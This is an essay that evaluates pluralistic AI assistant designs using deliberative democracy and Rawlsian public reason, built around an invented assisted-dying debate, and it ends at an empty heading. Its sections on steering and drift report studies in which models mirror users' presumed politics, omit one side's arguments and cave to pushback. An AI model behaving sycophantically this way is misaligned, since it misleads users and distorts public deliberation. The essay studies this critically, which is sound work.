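# Judging pluralistic AI assistants by deliberative democracy and public reason

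## Three kinds of pluralistic assistant

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about moral and political matters, many of which divide citizens in ways that facts alone can't settle. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research that studies how an assistant should handle such disagreement. Researchers have developed three main designs. An assistant can present the range of reasonable views, answer from an outlook that the user or the situation specifies, or give each answer as often as some population would give it. Philosophers have long debated what good public discussion requires, and their standards offer a way to judge these designs.

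### Why not one average answer?

In an invented case, the citizens of a country ask an assistant whether assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a dying patient end their own life, should be legal. Of the citizens, 60% are for it, 30% are against it, and 10% are for it only under strict limits. Some people on each side argue from religion. One opponent believes that life is God's to take, while one supporter believes that a merciful God would not demand a drawn-out death.

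Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that this method assumes there is an average preference worth fitting and treats the differences between people as noise. In the assisted-dying case, a system that simply maximizes approval will learn to answer "yes" every time, though only 60% of the public holds that view. A compromise such as "Yes, but only under strict limits" works no better, because only a tenth of the citizens believe it.

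Some evidence suggests that training on ratings narrows a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave multinational survey questions to several models before and after this kind of training. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's distribution of answers and that of real respondents, which is zero when the two are identical. After training, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These are old models, and the team offered the general claim as a hypothesis.

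Wu and Bodhwani (2026) grant in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that averaging can be useful when a system must choose an action. But an assistant that answers a citizen's question about assisted dying does not have to choose the law, because citizens do that through their parliament. Until they have chosen, they can benefit from hearing one another's reasons.

### The three definitions

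Sorensen and colleagues defined each design formally. Write x for a question, y for an answer and M for the model.

**The range-presenting assistant.** An answer counts as *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. (Rawls, the philosopher of public reason, uses "reasonable" for something else: a willingness to offer and keep fair terms with people who disagree.) Let R be the set of question-answer pairs that pass the weaker test. The window for a question is then every reasonable answer to it:

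W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

A model is range-presenting when M(x) = W(x), so that its response contains everything in the window and nothing from outside it. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the span of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A citizen who is against assisted dying would get something like this:

> Many people believe that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose when to die, and some add that mercy is a religious duty. Others believe that the law should never let doctors help end a life, because frail patients would feel pressured to agree, or because life belongs to God. A smaller group would allow it only for the terminally ill, with two doctors' consent and a waiting period.

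Her neighbour who is in favour would get the same answer. The hard part is deciding which views belong in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A 5% minimum would include the strict-limits view, but a 15% minimum would exclude it, though it may be the likeliest compromise. A window that is too wide creates false balance, making a fringe view seem equal to a well-supported one. To address this, they suggest stating how much support each view has. Researchers have also begun to measure whether real assistants cover the views people hold.

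**The user-steered assistant.** Here the model takes a second input, an attribute a, from a set A of outlooks it may adopt: a culture, a school of thought, a particular value. The model is steerable if M(x, a) is always an answer that faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Suppose the citizen asks for an answer from Catholic teaching:

> No. On this view, life is a gift held in trust, so neither patient nor doctor may deliberately end it. Refusing burdensome treatment is different, and the law should protect that choice. The state should also pay for good palliative care, so that nobody asks for death out of pain or loneliness.

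A neighbour who asked for a secular liberal answer would get the opposite conclusion, and both would have got what they asked for. Someone still has to decide which outlooks belong in A, since developers will want to exclude some, such as hateful ones.

Faithfulness is also harder to achieve than it looks, because a model can react strongly to a label and still get the group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani propose a check for cases where the attribute is a group of people:

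Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P₀ is the model's spread of answers without steering, P_s its spread with steering, P_H the group's real spread, and D a measure of the distance between two spreads. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. Now suppose, to extend the invented case, that the country's Catholics split 45% for, 45% against and 10% for strict limits. Told to answer as a Catholic citizen would, the model answers "no" every time; without that instruction it matches the national shares. Take D as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The unsteered model is then 0.15 away from real Catholics and the steered one is 0.55 away, so Δ is −0.40. The steering produced a caricature. (Had she asked for Catholic doctrine, a survey of Catholics would be the wrong yardstick, and one would check the answer against Church teaching.)

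**The opinion-matching assistant.** Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it is as likely to give each answer as G is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g names the people in question. With the whole country as the reference, the assistant would answer "yes" in 60% of conversations, "no" in 30%, and "only under strict limits" in 10%. The citizen who is against would most probably read:

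> Yes. Someone who is dying and in pain should be able to choose how it ends.

Whatever her own opinion, she had a three in ten chance of getting "no" instead. The design represents the range of views only across many answers, and she sees one of them. Even if she asked in ten fresh conversations, there would be a 35% chance that she never met the strict-limits view. Sorensen and colleagues have mostly research uses in mind for this design, such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. An assistant that told her "60% of citizens are in favour" would be doing something different, closer to presenting the range of views with the support for each.

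The design also needs a named population, and a model that matches the whole population can still misrepresent groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages still produces the correct overall split of 50–50.

These definitions conflict. An assistant that always presents every view in the window never gives the plain "yes" that most of the citizens would give, so its answers cannot also match theirs.

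### Steering and drift

The expression M(x, a) doesn't specify who supplies a, which matters a good deal in politics. Our citizen might type "answer from a Catholic point of view". She might instead type "I'm against assisted dying. Should it be legal?", which doesn't ask for an answer that shares her opinion. Or she might mention nothing, and the assistant might infer her outlook from stored details of earlier chats. If the answer leans her way in either of the last two cases, it does so without her having asked.

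Researchers disagree about how to classify personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steerable pluralism, since the model moves toward a particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two because predicting what one person prefers does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. For judging an assistant's effect on citizens, it is more useful to distinguish steering that a user requests from drift that she did not request. A user who asks for the Catholic case knows that it is one of several, but if her assistant has adjusted to her without telling her, she has no reason to suspect that her neighbour is reading something different.

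The second problem is usually called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants. Because agreement is often fine, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measure only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points.

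Moral questions make the definition harder to apply, because opposing assisted dying is not a mistake an assistant should correct. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users, includes a category called "value-level" sycophancy, which means consistently taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the context. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) separate agreement sycophancy (flattering or over-affirming the user) from perspective sycophancy (excessively mirroring the user's viewpoint), and concede that deciding what is excessive is a normative judgment. One workable test is to keep the question the same and change only the user. If two people who asked for no particular outlook get answers that lean in different directions, the assistant has drifted.

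Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a test of roughly this kind. They showed 13 models short news items, each with evidence for both the left-wing and the right-wing position, and asked for an opinion on the item. The prompt included a description of the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", an opinion from the user, both, or neither. A panel of three AI judges scored the replies. All 13 models shifted toward the politics they associated with the user's political type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The judges also found that 9% of replies left out one side's facts or arguments when the prompt gave no information about the user. The figure was 20% with a political type alone, 28% with a stated opinion alone, and 39% with both.

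One could object that a prompt which describes the user invites some tailoring. Perhaps, but it did not ask the models to take the user's side, and some of the shifts are hard to defend as service to anyone. When a user labelled as a committed conservative voiced a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved right. They followed the stereotype over the user's own words. (The judges agreed with each other less in these mixed cases, so the exact sizes are shaky.)

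Jain and colleagues used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 American college students. The model's political explanations mirrored a student's views more closely only when it could accurately infer those views from the chats, and the increase was modest, a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This suggests that mirroring could grow as assistants remember more and infer users' views better, unless developers train against it.

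### Products mix the designs

Commercial assistants do not follow any one definition. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example. By default, the assistant should take no stance and should present relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives. Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each. This is range-presenting, but the assistant should also divide its attention among the views according to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, which adds a little opinion-matching. If acceptance alone set the proportions, a 200-word answer in the invented case would devote 120 words to the arguments for, 60 to the arguments against and 20 to strict limits.

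Under the Model Spec, the assistant should generally argue any side that a user asks for, but under a separate rule, it should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws the same distinction between steering and drift, explaining that users may explicitly steer the point of view but that defaults such as objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the rules on contested questions. The Spec is a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet.

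The Spec also lets a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models supply a. The company can instruct the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, for example, and OpenAI notes that the person asking may not know. This is still steering on request, but the request comes from the company rather than the citizen. In ChatGPT itself, the Spec bars outside customization that would introduce biases or omissions and so undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

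### What the designs are for

Whether any of this is good depends on the purpose of public discussion, which two theories explain in detail. Deliberative democracy, whose best-known theorist is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that laws get their legitimacy from open discussion among the people who live under them. Habermas calls the network of such discussion the public sphere, where citizens form opinions that can guide and check their government.

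Public-reason liberalism owes most to the American philosopher John Rawls. It starts from the fact that free people will keep disagreeing about God and the good life, and it requires citizens and officials to justify political power with reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can accept. The believers on both sides of the assisted-dying question are a hard case for it.

Under both theories, an assistant should do more than satisfy or even inform its user. Its design should also help citizens who disagree reach a judgment together, since a citizen who opposes assisted dying will live under the same statute as a neighbour who supports it.

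## What deliberative democracy asks of an assistant

The citizen who opposes assisted dying wants her neighbour to vote against it too. She could make up a claim that legalization will double his health insurance premium, or she could give him her actual reasons and listen to his. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) built a theory of democracy on the difference between these approaches. He grew up in Nazi Germany and thought his childhood struggles to speak fluently might partly explain his interest in communication, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*.

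### Causing and convincing

In Habermas's terms, people act *strategically* when they try to get a result out of others by threats, rewards or deception. They act *communicatively* when they try to reach an understanding by offering reasons that the other person is free to reject. Epoché Magazine (2023) illustrates the difference with a repressive government, which makes its subjects obey by threatening violence, without trying to convince them that its rules are right. The made-up premium works similarly, because if the neighbour falls for it, he votes as she wants without judging the question for himself.

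Habermas (1984), in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, argued that speakers constantly make three kinds of claim, usually without spelling them out: that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they share with the listener, and that they mean it. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour, "We shouldn't legalize assisted dying, because frail patients will feel they are a burden." He can dispute the truth of this by pointing to the experience of countries that allow assisted dying. He can dispute its rightness by arguing that the law shouldn't deny everyone a choice in order to protect some. He can also question her sincerity by asking whether she would still oppose legalization if no patient ever felt pressured, because if she would, the reason she gave isn't really hers.

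People can settle such disputes by authority, tradition or force, but Habermas put giving reasons at the centre of rationality because it lets people find their mistakes and learn from them. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) added that anyone who asserts something takes on an obligation to defend it against all future objections, knowing that it may turn out to be false. A claim can satisfy everyone present and still be wrong, so by this standard a developer can learn little from high user ratings about whether an assistant's answers are justified.

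### The conditions of fair discussion

The same essay sets out a general principle: a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion. Habermas meant acceptance on the merits, as opposed to a bargain in which each side gets something it wants. Kant had thought that a person could run a test like this alone, by asking whether she could will a rule for everybody. Habermas objected that people understand themselves and their interests too differently for anyone to work out the answer in her own head. They have to ask one another, and he named four conditions for doing so fairly:

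- The discussion is open to anyone who could make a relevant contribution.
- All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
- They mean what they say.
- Nothing coerces them, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

Habermas held that people who argue in earnest already assume these conditions hold, though he did not think real meetings live up to them. If the citizen learned that her neighbour had agreed with her only because his employer was listening, she would no longer think the argument had persuaded him.

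The objection to Kant also applies to someone who thinks a question through with an assistant. The assistant may describe a neighbour's view more fully than she could have imagined it, which is a gain, but the neighbour has had no chance to tell her that the assistant got him wrong.

### Opinion and decision

Nobody could run a country as one fair discussion. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, Habermas divided the work between two tracks. In Feofanov's summary (*The Synthetic Public*, 2026), citizens form opinions informally, through the media and associations, while parliaments and courts make the formal decisions and must stay receptive to arguments from outside. Habermas called the force that such discussion can exert against money and bureaucracy "communicative power". Flynn complains in *Communicative Power* that Habermas neither used the term consistently nor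 explained its role precisely enough.

Participants in the two tracks have different duties. Legislators and judges weigh arguments under rules of procedure and then decide. Habermas (2006) says in *Political Communication in Media Society* that the informal public's main task is to raise issues, information and interpretations, so that several considered public opinions can form and compete.

An assistant belongs on the informal track, so what matters is the quality of the opinion the citizen takes into conversations and eventually to the polls. Habermas noted that mass media lack two features of real deliberation, face-to-face meeting and the audience's ability to answer speakers as equals. An assistant partly restores the second, since the citizen can interrupt and object as often as she likes, but her objections go only to a machine and don't reach her neighbour or the bishop whose argument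 it paraphrased.

### Half-private publics

*Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas, 2022) examines how digital media have changed the public sphere, six decades after Habermas's first book on the subject. Newspapers and broadcasters employ editors, who choose topics, check contributions and put them before one large audience. Platforms such as Facebook let everyone publish without an editor. Habermas compared this to printing, which made everyone a potential reader long before everyone could read. He thought users had similarly become authors before learning how to be good ones. Meanwhile, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines in Germany fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020.

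Habermas worried most about how people see the public sphere itself. Online, they address strangers with an intimacy once reserved for private letters, in circles that shut out dissent. These circles are neither public nor private. People who spend most of their time in them may stop seeing the national debate as a space that includes everyone, and see it instead as one more circle competing with their own. Habermas offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that he lacked the data to test it. He also granted that public debate had fallen well short of democratic standards before the internet.

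He was writing about social media, and assistants differ from it in one way that could help public debate and another that could harm it. In his description, platform companies neither produce nor edit what people read. A developer trains its assistant to compose every answer, so it can build in some of the care that editors used to take. But newspaper readers know that thousands of others have the same page in front of them and can bring it up at work, and even an echo chamber has other people in it. A citizen talks with her assistant alone, so if its answers have drifted toward her opinions, nobody else is there to notice.

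### More than adding up preferences

Deliberative democrats think people should discuss a question such as whether to legalize assisted dying, even if a poll could establish within a week that 60% of the country is in favor. Voting and polling add up people's preferences as they stand. On this view, discussion can improve those preferences first, and a minority has more reason to accept a law if the majority has heard its objections.

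Habermas cited an experiment by the political scientist Michael Neblo as evidence that discussion has this effect. Participants gave their opinions on issues such as affirmative action and flat taxes, debated them in groups five weeks later, and gave their opinions again after another five weeks. The groups' decisions were quite different from the participants' initial opinions, and the groups did not polarize. Habermas conceded that small-group studies like this give only limited support to a theory about whole nations.

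People can change their minds without coming to agree, however. "To argue is to contradict," Habermas wrote in 2022. He considered consensus in the public sphere unattainable, and thought citizens needed to share only the constitutional principles under which they dispute everything else. A later generation of theorists took clearer understanding as the goal, according to *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025).

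The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek defined this goal more precisely in *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007) as *meta-consensus*, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, even where people disagree on what to do. The citizen and her neighbour would have it if they both accepted that protecting the frail and respecting a dying person's choice are legitimate concerns, found each other's factual beliefs credible, and saw the same options.

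This can change the result of a vote even when everyone's favourite option stays the same. Suppose that a different electorate consists of three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Ban | Strict limits | Broad right |
| Moderates | Strict limits | Broad right | Ban |
| Liberals | Broad right | Ban | Strict limits |

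The liberals put strict limits last because they think it degrading for a dying person to plead before a panel of doctors. Two-thirds of voters now prefer a ban to strict limits, two-thirds prefer strict limits to a broad right, and two-thirds prefer a broad right to a ban. Whatever parliament passes, a majority would rather have something else. But if discussion persuades the liberals to judge the options by how much access they allow, with limited access better than none, they will move strict limits up to second place. Strict limits will then beat each alternative by two to one.

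Meta-consensus does not always lead to a compromise. In the country where 60% want full legalization, full legalization wins either way. Meta-consensus is also not always an improvement, because the liberals may have been right about the panels, and describing the options as "more or less access" hides their objection. Still, it is a more suitable aim for an assistant than agreement, and it can be measured, since researchers have built a Deliberative Reason Index on the idea. An assistant that pursued it would leave the verdict to the citizen and try to improve her understanding of the dispute.

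### One-sided parts of a balanced system

In a trial, each lawyer can fairly argue for one side because the other side has a lawyer too and the judge hears both. *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), by Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors, takes a similar view of democracy. It proposes judging the whole network of parliaments, courts, media, campaigns and everyday talk by how well it informs decisions, fosters mutual respect and includes everyone. A partisan newspaper or an angry protest may be poor deliberation on its own but still improve the system by forcing others to deal with a neglected problem. In his 2006 essay, Habermas similarly expected deliberation to filter out bad arguments "only across the system as a whole".

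This approach offers a defence of one-sided assistants. The citizen might use one to prepare the best case against assisted dying before she meets her neighbour, who has used another to prepare the case for it. Groups that the majority ignores may need such help most. They have long formed counterpublics, forums of their own where they work out what they think.

This defence of a one-sided assistant holds only if something else in the system supplies the other side and the user encounters it. Mansbridge and her co-authors warned that a system can fail when its parts are so disconnected that good arguments in one never influence another. It can also fail when the parts are so closely linked that they no longer correct one another. Assistants could contribute to both failures. Private conversations with them may cut people off from the rest of the system. And as Ashkinaze and colleagues point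 out, a small number of general-purpose models serve a very diverse public, so a slant in one model can appear in many places at once. Anyone who uses this defence should be able to name what supplies the other side, because otherwise it would excuse any assistant.

### Four tests

The theory yields four tests of how an assistant handles a contested public question.

**Exposure.** People learn from being contradicted, so an assistant should present the strongest arguments against the user's view. Suppose the citizen says she opposes assisted dying and asks whether it should be legal. The assistant passes if it makes the case for legalising it so well that her neighbour, who supports it, would accept the case as his own. If he is religious, that includes his belief that a merciful God would not demand a drawn-out death. The assistant fails if it mentions the other side without giving its reasons,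 as in "Some people feel that patients should have a choice, but critics point to serious dangers."

**Reason-giving.** She can examine a position only if she knows the reasons for it. An assistant passes this test if it connects each position to its grounds and shows where the two sides disagree. "60% of citizens are in favour and 30% are against" fails even though it is accurate, and so does "Catholics tend to object," because neither gives a reason. The sides may disagree about evidence, such as whether frail patients feel pressured where the practice is legal, or about questions evidence alone can't settle, such as how much risk to those patients would justify refusing everyone else. The reasons don't have to be philosophical arguments. The later theorists whom Ashkinaze and colleagues describe also valued testimony and storytelling, so a nurse's account of a bad death would count.

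**Answerability** means that whoever makes a claim should be ready to defend it. Suppose the assistant has written that legal safeguards protect the frail, and a user asks how anyone knows. The assistant passes if it produces evidence, explains how strong that evidence is, and narrows or drops the claim when the user finds a real flaw. It fails if it only replies that "there are many perspectives on this", or if it drops the claim because the user sounds annoyed. An assistant that yields to any pushback is as unresponsive to the user's reasons as one that never yields, even though its sycophancy can look like open-mindedness.

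Deliberative democracy needs people to bring the opinions they form in private back to other citizens. An assistant passes this test if a user comes away more willing and better able to talk with a neighbour who disagrees with her, perhaps with a question only he can answer, such as what he saw when his father was dying. It fails if she decides she has now heard the other side and needn't talk to him. Researchers can't tell from the chat transcript which happened, so they have to find out what users do afterwards.

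An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how American doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over an algorithm for allocating kidneys. Not everyone was happy with the result, but because they had to keep dealing with one another, they reached a rough consensus that most could accept.

If an assistant fails on exposure or reasons, a newspaper or an outspoken sister could make up for it. A failure on return is harder to make up for, because a citizen who has withdrawn from other people won't hear from the sister either.

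### Can a language model mean what it says?

Habermas required participants to mean what they say, and it is doubtful that a language model means anything. When it writes "I find this argument troubling", it may not be troubled by anything. If it doesn't mean what it writes, then on a strict reading of Habermas it makes no validity claims, and a citizen talking with it is no more in a discussion than she would be if she were reading a book.

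Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, but much of the standard still applies even if models have none. Claims about truth and rightness concern the patients and the law. She can check the grounds for these claims, and whether the grounds are sound doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

Sincerity is the difficult requirement. Habermas held that speakers cannot prove their sincerity by argument and can only show it by acting consistently with what they say. The test for drift is therefore also a test of an assistant's conduct. If it calls an argument weak in one user's chat and strong in another's, it is behaving as an insincere person would, and users can object to that without any theory of machine minds. The developer's aims matter too, because a company that trains an assistant to keep users pleased is acting strategically toward them, however reasonable the answers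 sound.

Developers can also take responsibility in a way that models can't. In 2022 Habermas argued that platforms should be liable for false news even when they neither produce nor edit it. The case for holding a developer responsible is stronger, since it trained the system that wrote the answer. The developer therefore has to share in answering for what the assistant says. It can publish its rules for contested questions, let outsiders test its models, and correct the problems they find.

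This is still a weaker form of answerability than citizens owe one another. If a user's objection convinces her neighbour, he may repeat it to his wife. An assistant can concede the same objection and then make its original claim to the next user, because the objection normally stays in the chat where she raised it. But she can repeat the assistant's arguments outside the chat, and when she does, they become her own claims, which she can mean and has to defend.

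### An ideal that nobody meets

In *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic*, Cook writes that Habermas's cure for ailing democracies "may seem irredeemably idealistic", since only a far more democratic society would give all citizens the chance to debate freely and at length. The ideal may also favour the articulate. A lawyer who opposes assisted dying, for example, will probably out-argue a home carer who supports it, whichever of them is right. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) examine an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate citizens' assemblies.

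Habermas denied that deliberation was a far-fetched ideal. He observed that people go on voting as if every vote counted and go to court expecting a fair hearing. They are often disappointed, but elections and courts would break down if everyone gave up these expectations. Similarly, the conditions of fair discussion provide what he called "nonarbitrary standards" for finding out what has gone wrong with public communication. The four tests can be used to compare an assistant with another assistant, or with the television and like-minded friends that the citizen would otherwise rely on, without requiring the assistant to be perfect.

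That answers Cook better than it answers the carer, because a standard that measures eloquence will always favour the lawyer. Counting testimony as a reason helps. An assistant could also help the carer turn what she has seen into an argument that the lawyer has to answer, though the editing might remove whatever made her account convincing.

The Knight Institute essay questions whether this is the right standard. It says deliberative theorists imagine rational, well-educated individuals who set aside their interests, whereas most people form their politics in families and groups. According to the essay, people compromise because they expect to face the same opponents again, and parties, movements and associations keep them taking part. This is a reason to interpret the return test broadly. A citizen who takes the question back to her parish has returned to public life as much as one who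 debates her neighbour, provided that the parish has to deal with people who disagree with it.

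## What public reason asks of an assistant

In the citizen's parish, almost everyone believes that life is God's to take, so she can argue from that belief there without defending it. Her neighbour doesn't share it. If her side wins the vote, he will be bound by a ban on assisted dying, perhaps when he is dying himself, and she will have given him no reason for it that he accepts. A deliberative democrat would ask whether the two had discussed the question fairly, while John Rawls (1921–2002) would ask how she could justify the ban to him.

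Rawls had considered becoming a priest but lost his faith while serving as an infantryman in the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. He set out his account of public reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded in 2005) and revised it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He told his editor that the 1997 essay was by far the best statement he had written on the subject.

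### Why free people keep disagreeing

Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the causes of lasting disagreement among careful, honest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six, and all of them apply to assisted dying. The evidence on whether safeguards work is complex and conflicting. People who accept the same considerations weigh them differently. The term "unbearable suffering" is vague. A nurse who has watched bad deaths will read the evidence differently from a man whose sister wanted to die and then recovered. There are serious considerations on both sides, which makes an overall verdict hard to reach, and no law can accommodate every value at once.

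The citizen can accept all this and still believe that she is right about God, but she has to give up the idea that her neighbour must be stupid or selfish to disagree. For Rawls, *reasonable* citizens accept the burdens of judgment, offer one another fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms if others do, even when doing so is against their own interests.

From this he drew a principle of legitimacy, that citizens may properly use political power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. For particular laws, they must sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons.

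For Rawls, people must be able to accept a reason as well as understand it. He remarked that Servetus, whom the Protestants of Geneva burned for heresy, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead. An assistant might explain the belief that life belongs to God so well that the neighbour understands it completely. That would pass the exposure test, but he would still have no reason to accept the ban. Rawls didn't require agreement, however. If the citizen argues that frail patients need protection, the neighbour can accept this as a good reason and still think that the freedom to choose outweighs it. If he loses the vote, he can regard the law as mistaken but legitimate.

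### Sorting the arguments

Rawls held that citizens owe one another a moral *duty of civility* to be able to explain how political values such as equal liberty and fair opportunity support the positions they vote for on basic political questions. He did not think this should be a legal duty, because that would violate free speech.

Rawls later decided that his early account excluded too much, and he added a *proviso*. People may bring their religion or philosophy into political argument at any time, provided that in due course they also give public reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. He left open how soon these reasons must be given and by whom.

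Rawls signed the "Philosophers' Brief", which urged the US Supreme Court to recognize a right to assisted dying, and later discussed arguments on both sides in a 1998 interview with Commonweal, a Catholic magazine. The table applies his distinctions to the invented country.

| Argument | Kind of reason | A public reason for the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Life belongs to God | Religious doctrine | The law should protect every life equally, including the lives of people who feel worthless |
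| A merciful God would not demand a drawn-out death | Religious doctrine | The state should not make people endure pain without a strong public purpose |
| Directing one's own life to its end is the highest human good | Secular doctrine | Citizens should be free to make the most personal decisions for themselves |
| Frail, poor or lonely patients would feel pressured | Public | Already public |
| Parliament, not judges, should settle so divisive a question | Public | Already public |

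Secular reasons aren't always public reasons, but people often equate the two, so the third row may seem surprising. Rawls distinguished political autonomy from moral autonomy. Political autonomy is a citizen's legal independence and equal share in power, and everyone can value it. Moral autonomy is an ideal of life in which people examine and choose their deepest aims for themselves. Many religious people reject that ideal, so it can't justify a law to them. A professor's argument that dependence makes life worthless is therefore no more a public reason than a bishop's argument from scripture.

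The entries in the right-hand column are separate reasons, not translations. Someone could accept "Protect every life equally" without accepting "life belongs to God", or the reverse. The citizen therefore has to find a second reason that she also believes, which is harder than rewording the first.

A public reason can also be a bad one. Rawls agreed that the political theorist Michael Walzer's argument about pressure on vulnerable people was within public reason, but he wasn't sure it was a good argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought the Court should leave so controversial a question to continuing public debate, and Rawls called this a good political argument against the brief he himself had signed.

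Sorting the arguments will not settle the question. *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy* describes the aim as narrowing a disagreement and leaving the rest to ordinary democratic deliberation. Much disagreement remains here, because both sides still have public arguments. If these seem evenly balanced, Rawls would have voters choose the ordering of political values they sincerely find most reasonable, rather than break the tie with their religion or philosophy. Critics reply that public reason is sometimes inconclusive, and that a voter who has weighed liberty against protection and found them equal has only religion or philosophy left to decide by.

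### Does the rule silence believers?

Catholics have raised a deeper objection. First Things' *Public Morality, Public Reason* argues that Catholic political thought is in large part an inquiry into human nature and destiny, so a theory that sets those subjects aside is incompatible with it. Michael Sandel (1994), reviewing *Political Liberalism*, also found public reason too restrictive, and asked how Rawls could condemn slavery without presupposing some fuller moral view. In the Commonweal interview, Bernard Prusak described the believer's complaint that having to argue in terms everybody recognizes means renouncing the truth as she knows it.

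Rawls answered, "No, you're not being asked to renounce it!" She may state her religious reasons in full if she also gives other reasons, a condition Rawls called the proviso. He replied to Sandel that slavery plainly violates the equal basic liberties, which any reasonable political view must protect. He also thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met the proviso, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported those liberties. In *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001), he added that people can call it unreasonable to enforce a doctrine by law without calling the doctrine untrue, and that they can and should say this of their own beliefs.

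Rawls also cited Cardinal Joseph Bernardin as a Catholic who had done what Rawls asked. Bernardin argued against a right to abortion on the grounds of public peace, the protection of human rights, and commonly accepted standards of moral behaviour. Rawls thought the argument was clearly public in form, though he did not judge whether it succeeded.

These replies answer the charge of silencing, but they don't remove the burden on a citizen whose only objection to assisted dying is that life belongs to God. Rawls would let her bear witness, as Quaker pacifists do, by stating her religious reason for dissent while accepting the law. She may find that a poor substitute for a say in the law. A secular liberal will seldom face this burden, because he already thinks in terms close to the language of rights.

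An assistant could lighten her burden by helping her look for public reasons she actually holds. But if its developer trained it to leave religion out of political answers, it could also silence her in a way Rawls never proposed. In the invented country, such an assistant would misrepresent both camps, since each includes people who base their arguments on God.

### Does the standard reach a private chat?

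Rawls limited public reason to basic rights, the structure of government and the main questions of economic and social justice. It applies most strictly to judges, but also to other officials and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens should think of themselves as if they were legislators, and hold officials to the same standard. Rawls said that public reason does not apply to the *background culture* of churches, universities and clubs, where people may argue as they like, "nor to media of any kind".

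Rawls observed that Habermas's public sphere is what he himself called the background culture. An assistant is part of that culture when a citizen consults it at home. On Rawls's terms, then, she may ask for as much theology as she likes and the assistant may provide it, just as a Catholic newspaper may print Catholic arguments.

An assistant's wide reach is a good reason for its developer to treat faiths and parties fairly, but not to keep theology out of private answers. Rawls pictured the background culture as a great many associations, each with its own way of reasoning, whereas a few companies' models now answer questions in parishes, universities and newsrooms alike. That difference is real, but a persuasive assistant still does not fine or imprison anyone, and Rawls exempted television networks from public reason even though they also reached most of a country.

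A better argument for applying the standard is that assistants draft political speeches and letters. Rawls held candidates responsible for what their campaign managers say on their behalf, and a candidate who reads out a speech that an assistant wrote is surely responsible for that too. Citizens also use assistants for political advocacy, on a smaller scale. In one conversation, a citizen may ask what her church teaches, then work on a letter to her member of parliament, and then decide how to vote. The assistant can't treat the whole exchange as private theology or as public justification, because it contains both.

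The standard of public reason applies to particular uses of an assistant. When a user explores ideas privately, it gives no grounds for filtering what the assistant tells her. When she justifies a law to others, she needs public reasons, and the assistant should be able to help her find them. When an official uses the assistant to explain or carry out a law, Rawls's requirements apply in full.

### When the government is the customer

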